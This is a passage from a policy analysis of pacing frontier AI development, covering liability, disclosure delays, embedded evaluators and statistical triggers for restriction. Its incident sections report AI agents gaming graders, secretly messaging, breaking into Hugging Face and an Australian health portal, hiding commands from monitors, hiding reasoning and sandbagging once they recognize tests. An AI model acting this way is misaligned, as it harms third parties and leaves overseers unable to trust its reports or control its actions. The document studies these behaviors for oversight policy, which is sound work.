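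Product liability may also miss models that developers use only internally, the stage of development that most worries advocates of pacing. About 95 percent of the agents that escaped in the Hugging Face incident ran an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight. OpenAI hadn't sold that model to anyone, so a lawsuit would probably have to be based on careless conduct instead of a defective product.

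OpenAI's behavior since then supports both sides. It paused reinforcement learning and slowed its broader development though no law required it to, as Sacks would predict. According to Rodriguez, it later released Astra even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

Europe will soon provide a better test. Strict product-liability rules take effect there on December 9, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If developers keep releasing models in Europe that their own testers can't vouch for, it will be hard to argue that liability is enough.

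### Rules that protect the companies asking for them

Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, makes a similar argument about Amodei's November proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he says they would let frontier companies, which can afford large legal teams, write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei does not discuss how to restrain the officials who would have the power to stop AI.

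A rule's design determines whether it protects the leading companies. A fixed limit on capability just above today's best models would help the leaders by keeping challengers from overtaking them. A waiting period does the most harm to the company whose newest model speeds up research the most, which is usually a leader. Expensive paperwork hurts small companies more, though a revenue threshold like the one in the California and New York laws would exempt them until they grow. If a rule harms the leaders more than their challengers, the charge of regulatory capture is wrong for that rule, whatever its supporters hoped to gain.

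The accusation about motive needs different evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei published his November essay 11 days after Anthropic's stock-market debut. The company had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month among the risk factors in its October 26 filing. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the essay.

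Sacks said the companies would earn goodwill if they slowed voluntarily, and that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's delay counts slightly in its favor by this test. But the test can't distinguish a company that wants protection from one that sincerely wants a slowdown but is afraid to go first, because neither will slow down alone.

Motive matters most when the company is the only source of the evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

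## Who detects the warning signs

A developer usually sees signs of danger in its models before anyone else does, and it has the most to lose if those signs lead to a restriction. A pacing regime could watch five kinds of signal:

| Signal | What it can show | Who sees it first | Who has reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What a model can do when asked | The developer, and any testers it invites | The developer, if a high score brings a restriction |
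| Incidents | What models do unasked, and whether safeguards hold | The developer or the victim | Both, since an incident also exposes the victim's weak security |
| Share of research done by AI | How close a company is to recursive self-improvement | The developer | The developer, from rivals as well as regulators |
| Growth in training compute | How large the next models may be | The developer and its chip and data center suppliers | The same companies, to protect sales and plans |
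| Staff reports | What insiders worry about, including ignored warnings | Colleagues and managers | Managers, and staff who fear for their jobs |

Growth in compute is probably the easiest of these for outsiders to track, because it requires large data centers and chip orders. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor it without anyone's cooperation. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, as shown by the modest training runs behind most of the 2026 Claude models.

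The share of research done by AI bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, but companies measure it in different ways. Anthropic has published the share of its code that Claude writes. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If writing code takes up 30 percent of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, the other 70 percent still takes as long as before, so research goes only about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7).

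Better measures exist, but they are mostly private. METR found that the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). An outside reader could not check any of these.

### The attack on Hugging Face

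In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a string of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could leave each other messages by creating folders on a shared server for software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

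The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. But they expected the grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the grader worked.

The agents reached the internet on July 8 and entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It found the link to its agents on July 20, told Hugging Face, and disclosed the link publicly on July 21.

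Counted from the break-in, OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents. Counted from the first warning, it took about eight weeks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists what its staff had already seen:

- Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
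- On July 5, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the package server, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and fixed what they had found. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, a day before agents got out again.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its alarms worked, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the message board meant. More alarms would have helped little unless they reached someone who understood what the agents were doing.

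Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI limited their review to events between June 26 and July 13 and excluded its own investigation, so it is the only source for the May warnings. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this worry affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but it is not fully independent because it relies on companies to invite it back.

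### The Australian health portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. When the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some data, the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The incident is most useful for showing how long it takes other people to learn of such an event.

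| Step | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks in | July 11 | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) |
| OpenAI identifies its agent | July 20, 9 days later | By August 12, up to 54 days later |
| OpenAI tells the victim | The same day | September 10, at least 29 days later |

Australian ministers and the press give the total as 84 days, counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. Measured in a single time zone, it was just under 83 days.

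OpenAI had no live warning of the Australian break-in. It found the incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then spent about a month "validating and investigating the facts", according to its statement in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI emailed its warning to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff read it almost 36 hours later. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.

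On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports, which don't appear to include the Australian case. The framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It makes sense to delay publishing a security hole that the victim hasn't fixed, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

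A lag of this length would also undermine the 60-to-90-day legal waiting period that Amodei proposes. If a model broke into a system in its first week of testing, the waiting period could end before anyone outside the company heard about the break-in.

Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that count yet. Companies that haven't searched their old runs as widely as OpenAI may have incidents they don't know about.

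### When models recognize a test

Tests should give earlier warning than incidents, but a safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning.

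A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in a fraction f of the tests it doesn't recognize, and always behaves well in the share r that it does. Its chance of passing n independent tests is:

chance of passing = (1 − f × (1 − r))ⁿ

If f is 40 percent and the model recognizes none of ten tests, it has a 0.6 percent chance of passing them all, so a clean record is strong evidence of safety. If it recognizes half of them, as Astra did, the chance rises to 11 percent. If it recognizes 90 percent, the chance is 66 percent, and a clean record is very weak evidence. Adding tests helps only if they differ enough that the model can't learn to recognize them all by the same clue.

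Testers can't fix this by adding a safety margin to the score, because recognizing a test can change a model's behavior in more than one direction. Some models have deliberately done badly on capability tests after working out that a high score would keep developers from deploying them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went after the grader because they knew they were being graded.

Records of what models do in a company's daily work are less exposed to this problem, but they have others. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident contained commands that agents had disguised as different ones. Also, only people inside the company can see such records.

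An ordinary outside test doesn't give that view. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack, through an online connection and under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. The results came out on June 26, the day agents in one of OpenAI's own test runs took over the package server.

### What embedded evaluators can see and say

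Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap. In his September essay, Amodei promised them ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He cited the precedent of supervisors who work inside large banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12.

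Anthropic announced its first team on October 15. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most fully described:

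| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from set categories | Preapproved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
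| Publishing | No company veto, but narrow redactions in categories set in advance | The company may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Objecting to redactions | May say publicly whether they were justified | May explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, because a new one might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

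METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business Faculty and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's other three agreements are no broader than its agreement with Apollo. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had asked for a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's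 list.

Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An exchange like the one in June over whether to stop the ExploitGym run may well have happened there. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, which is a fair description of a pilot, although Altman had promised more than that.

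Earlier work suggests that even limited access is worth having. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI to attack its system for monitoring agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than two months later. The evaluators weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

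Money is less of a concern for METR because its standard policy is to refuse payment for independent assessments. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidized computing and doesn't tie payment to results, according to a summary of its 2025 policy by the marketing firm Stan Ventures.

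Evaluators' dependence on the companies for access is the harder kind to remove. The companies choose their evaluators, and METR, the only one at Anthropic's top level, also works for Anthropic's main rival. If either company shut METR out, few organizations could take its place. An evaluator that objects can publish, dispute a redaction or leave. The announced terms include no power for evaluators to stop a training run and no duty for the company to respond.

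### Government institutes

Governments already have expert testers. During voluntary testing in 2025, the US government's CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's safeguards made the flaws look harmless at first, but CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the AI to build an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

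A government institute can combine what it learns from several companies with secret intelligence, which a nonprofit can't. But unless the law gives CAISI access, it needs the companies' agreement to run tests, just as METR does. A podcast discussion on ChinaTalk also put CAISI's budget at $10 million, a small fraction of what METR has raised.

### Staff who speak up

Employees can see things that tests don't measure, such as a manager dismissing an alert. They also take the largest personal risk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

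The researchers call that a pretext. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job, and gave him no details and nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni says OpenAI implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

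The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but the effect on other employees may be the same either way. If OpenAI's staff don't know what the three did wrong, their safest course is to say as little as possible to outsiders, including the assessors who arrived six weeks later.

A company's written policy isn't enough to prevent this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers by law, which would at least let employees know in advance what they can safely report.

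### Whether one detector would have been enough

No single detector would have caught both of the summer's incidents in time. OpenAI saw the early signs of the Hugging Face attack but misread them, and it didn't notice the Australian break-in for weeks. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and shut it out in two days. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, learned of the break-in from OpenAI.

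An embedded evaluator with access to security alerts might have questioned the decision in June to let the test run continue. None of OpenAI's four agreements clearly provides for such an evaluator. METR's proposal had included analyzing internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example. A worried employee could also have reported the decision. But neither could have reported the Australian break-in in June unless someone had first found it among billions of runs.

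Government institutes would have heard sooner if OpenAI had been under a strict duty to report. A three-day legal deadline for telling victims would have shortened the Australian delay by at least 26 days, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the break-in sooner. Only monitoring that catches agents while they are running could have done that, and it would have to be harder to evade than the system METR and Redwood tested that same summer.

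## How much error a trigger can tolerate

When OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June 2026, they missed a real danger. But a company that stopped a run after every odd alert would get little done, and its staff would soon start ignoring the alerts. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, and the answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

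### The basic rule

Suppose an official must decide whether to restrict a model. Given the evidence so far, the model is dangerous with probability p. Restricting a safe model causes a loss C, and failing to restrict a dangerous one causes a loss L. On average, restricting costs (1 − p) × C and not restricting costs p × L. Restricting is therefore better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

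p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the official should restrict only models that are more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10 percent chance of danger is enough. Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis.

The rule assumes that a model is either dangerous or safe, that the official can only restrict it or leave it alone, and that only average losses matter. Someone who would accept almost any other loss to avoid ruin would set a lower threshold for restricting it.

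L is less than the full harm of a catastrophe, because a restriction does harm C even when the danger is real, and it rarely removes the danger completely. If a catastrophe would do harm H and the restriction would prevent a fraction e of it, then L is e × H − C, and the bar is C ÷ (e × H). The bar is therefore twice as high for a restriction that prevents half the harm as for one that prevents all of it. If a Chinese company would soon build the same dangerous model anyway, an American restriction prevents little of the harm, so e is small.

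C depends on how long a mistaken restriction lasts. If officials can recognize a false alarm and lift the restriction within a month, C is only the loss from a month's delay.

### A worked example

Suppose 2 percent of new frontier models are dangerous in some specified way, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 safe models. So only 180 of the 670 flagged models, or 27 percent, are dangerous. Of the 9,330 models that pass, 20, or 0.2 percent, are dangerous.

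The test gives the right answer about 95 percent of the time, yet most of the models it flags are safe, simply because safe models are so much more common. Whether 27 percent is enough to justify a restriction depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm:

| Loss from a miss (L) | Bar | Before the test (2%) | Flagged (27%) | Passed (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × C | 0.1% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
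| 100 × C | 1% | Restrict | Restrict | Leave alone |
| 10 × C | 9% | Leave alone | Restrict | Leave alone |
| 2 × C | 33% | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the official should leave even a flagged model alone, so there is no point in running this test. If it is 10 times as bad, the official should restrict only a flagged model. If it is 100 times as bad, the restriction applies until the model passes the test. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the model would also have to pass a second, independent test.

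### Burden of proof

People usually argue about this as a question of who bears the burden of proof. In the 100 × C row, the developer has to show that its model is safe before it can proceed, while in the 10 × C row the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous. The test and the evidence are the same in both rows, so two people who disagree about the burden of proof may do so because they disagree about how bad a miss would be, or about p. Someone who thinks 10 percent of new models are dangerous would restrict them by default even if a miss were only 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

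*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who want strong evidence before policymakers act. It quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". It also quotes seventeen researchers who want risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". The researchers' demand fits the rule well, because a highly committal policy has a large C.

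By the same reasoning, policies that impose little burden need very little evidence to justify them. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing limits on what developers may do. But they argue that it strengthens the case for requiring developers to register models, document risks and report incidents, because these duties impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. A regulator who doesn't know p therefore has a good reason to impose them, because that evidence would help to estimate it.

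They also warn that a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this history led engineers to neglect safety warnings. If one launch in 25 ended in disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen about 69 percent of the time (0.96⁹), so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A few years without an AI catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety, especially since the models keep changing.

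As with safety cases, the burden of proof also decides what happens when the evidence is poor. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR reported something close to this from inside the company six months later. The review would have been grounds for a restriction if Anthropic had to prove its case, but not if a regulator had to prove danger.

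### How noisy the real measures are

The worked example assumes that everyone agrees on whether the test flagged the model, but with real measures they often don't. METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR published three estimates of the model's time horizon, each based on a different way of scoring the cheating.

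Suppose a law imposed a restriction at 24 hours. Legislators could apply that number to METR's best estimate, or to either end of its 95 percent interval:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimate | 95% interval | Best estimate reaches 24 hours | Upper end reaches it | Lower end reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | No | Yes | No |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 | Yes | Yes | No |
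| Successes | Over 270 hours | None published | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

If the law uses the best estimate, whether the restriction applies depends on how METR scores cheating. If it uses the upper end of the interval, the restriction applies however METR scores cheating. If it uses the lower end, the restriction does not apply in the two cases with a published interval. Choosing among the three again depends on L and C. The upper end suits someone who fears misses, because the restriction then applies unless testers can rule out a 24-hour horizon.

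METR normally counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for measuring honest skill, but it makes a model that cheats more look less capable, which is the opposite of what a danger trigger needs. Counting cheating as success is also wrong, because a model that finds the answer in hidden code hasn't shown that it could write the code. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art.

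A 24-hour trigger also falls where METR's tests were weakest. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but changing the tasks can change the estimates even when the models stay the same. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. A law that refers to a 24-hour horizon would therefore have to name the version of the test.

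The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling about every four months, an error of that size would trigger the restriction nearly five months early or late. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This is a reason to base triggers on how fast capabilities are growing, although measuring a growth rate takes several models, so the warning would come later.

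Anthropic already has a trigger of this kind. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR estimated from Anthropic's benchmark index that progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Treating the uncertainty as roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40 percent chance that the true figure exceeds 2.

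The measurements therefore can't show whether Cotra is right that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

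A model can also cross a threshold while posing little danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come while p is still low, so whoever writes the rule has to decide how much restriction a low p can justify.

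Scores can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. A program called a harness passes each game to the model and manages what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

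The two scores also came from different reasoning settings, but that made little difference. At the same maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the second. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness even with its reasoning turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games had similarly risen from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI enabled these two memory features (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)).

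ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now publishes both results. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other better shows what the model can do as its maker runs it. A trigger should use the second score, because a model's danger depends on its ability with good tools. But the developer knows best which tools suit its model and, like the invented company Birch, may prefer a crude set-up.

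### Repeated testing

Even a good test produces false alarms if officials run it often enough. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models. If officials run it on ten safe models and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A regulator who used this test on five companies' models twice a year would be more likely than not to raise a false alarm within two years, even if every model were safe.

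Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a clinical trial while it is still running. If a drug has no effect, a single analysis at the usual standard has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding one. If researchers analyze the data at five evenly spaced points during the trial and stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14 percent. They therefore fix the number of analyses in advance and divide the 5 percent chance of error among them.

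A common method, the O'Brien–Fleming design, sets a much stricter bar for early looks at the data than for later ones. With five looks, researchers stop at the first only if chance alone would produce such a result no more than about five times in a million, while at the last look about 4 in 100 is enough. Early results come from few patients, and a large early difference often shrinks as more data come in. An independent committee usually examines the interim results so that they don't influence the people running the trial.

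An AI regulator could also fix the number of tests in advance and decide how many false alarms to accept overall. To keep the chance of any false alarm in ten tests at 5 percent, it could let each test wrongly flag only about 0.5 percent of safe models. With that stricter cut-off, the test in the example would catch 64 percent of dangerous models instead of 90 percent, assuming the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width.

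Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should reject that trade. But if a miss is only twice as bad, the stricter test is the useful one, because a model it flags has a 72 percent chance of being dangerous, well above the 33 percent bar. So a skeptic who would ignore the original test might agree to a trigger with a stricter cut-off.

The analogy with medicine fails at the early looks. A trial studies one drug, so evidence builds up, and waiting for the next look usually does little harm. An AI developer replaces its models every few months, and a dangerous one might do damage before the next look. When deciding whether to stop a trial, committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and an AI regulator would do better to copy that practice than the strict early bar.

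### Several signals and graded responses

A regulator can also reduce errors by combining tests. Suppose a model takes two independent tests, each with the error rates from the example:

| Result | Chance the model is dangerous | L = 100 × C | L = 10 × C | L = 2 × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 87% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| One flags it | 3.7% | Restrict | Leave alone | Leave alone |
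| Neither flags it | 0.02% | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

These three officials disagreed about what to do with a model flagged by one test. If a second test is added, they disagree only when the two results differ. Agreement between tests is therefore useful politically as well as statistically, provided the tests fail for different reasons. A model that recognizes when it is being tested may pass both, and the second pass would then add almost no evidence.

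Real signals also differ from each other more than this table suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Yet even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, was a 50 percent success rate on tasks that would take a person 11.3 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam concludes from such company data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do on real research.

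Part of the gap comes from the kind of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Poor judgment offers some reassurance about fully automated research, but much less about cyberattacks, where the attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked. A trigger should therefore require signals to agree only if they bear on the same danger.

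Signals that look far apart are sometimes consistent. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, although the company's progress had only about doubled in speed. Cotra explains that both could be true because better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside training compute. Algorithms would therefore have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speedup would have to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries would also run out sooner, so she raises the estimate to roughly ten. She calls this very uncertain, and METR's review in May noted that people are poorly calibrated in surveys of this kind, so the match is only modest support.

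Graded responses deal with error by making each mistake smaller. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 500 units, and a regulator can choose among three responses:

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Best choice when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests and closer monitoring | 1 | 20% | 1% |
| A cap on research compute | 10 | 60% | 4.5% |
| A halt | 40 | 90% | 20% |

Each bar is the extra cost of a step divided by the extra harm it prevents. For the cap, that is 9 units divided by 200, or 4.5 percent. A regulator who could choose only between a halt and nothing would halt when p passed about 9 percent. With the full range of responses, the regulator would already take a useful smaller step at 5 percent and would still avoid a full halt at 10 percent. Small measurement errors then mostly move the response by one step. The Institute for Progress wants measures that would cost little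 if the danger never appeared, and by this reasoning those should come first.

The steps have to allow for sudden jumps in capability. If a model goes from harmless to dangerous in one training run, officials who must begin with closer monitoring will be a step or two behind. Each step also gives the developer a new decision to contest. A single trigger is easier to explain and harder to bargain over, but it needs better measurements than anyone has now.

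### Whether anyone can estimate the losses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, they write that estimating the probability of risk from AI as capable as people "is not meaningful", because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, a rule that compares p with a bar is meaningless too. L is just as hard to estimate, since nobody has observed the catastrophe in question.

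They are right that the inputs are guesses. The test's error rates are guesses too, because nobody has a collection of models known to be catastrophically dangerous on which to check that the test catches 90 percent of them. But officials still have to decide, and any decision implies something about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the example, refusing to restrict a flagged model makes sense only if a miss is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm (490 ÷ 180), and restricting a model that has passed makes sense only if a miss is more than about 466 times as bad (9,310 ÷ 20). Anyone whose ratio lies between those numbers should do as the test indicates, so an official can be unsure about L by a factor of 100 and still know what to do.

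Uncertainty about p is a bigger problem. If only 0.2 percent of new models are dangerous, the whole range rises about tenfold, and a flagged model justifies a restriction only if a miss is at least 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people whose estimates of p differ that much may still disagree after seeing the same result.

The rule also fails if someone treats L as infinite, as people may be tempted to do because of the risk of human extinction. The bar then falls to zero, and no evidence could ever end a restriction. But a restriction can also risk catastrophe, for example by letting a more careless developer take the lead. C would then be infinite too, and the formula would give no answer. Someone who thinks extinction is at stake should compare its probability with and without the restriction.

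### Training to the test

If a company's permission to continue depends on a score, the company has a reason to influence that score. *How to game the METR plot* describes how a developer could raise a model's estimated horizon. When the essay appeared, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, and most of them were cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, which companies already train for. Solving one or two more would raise the estimate significantly. Training for such tasks can make a model look more capable than it is in general, which leads to false alarms.

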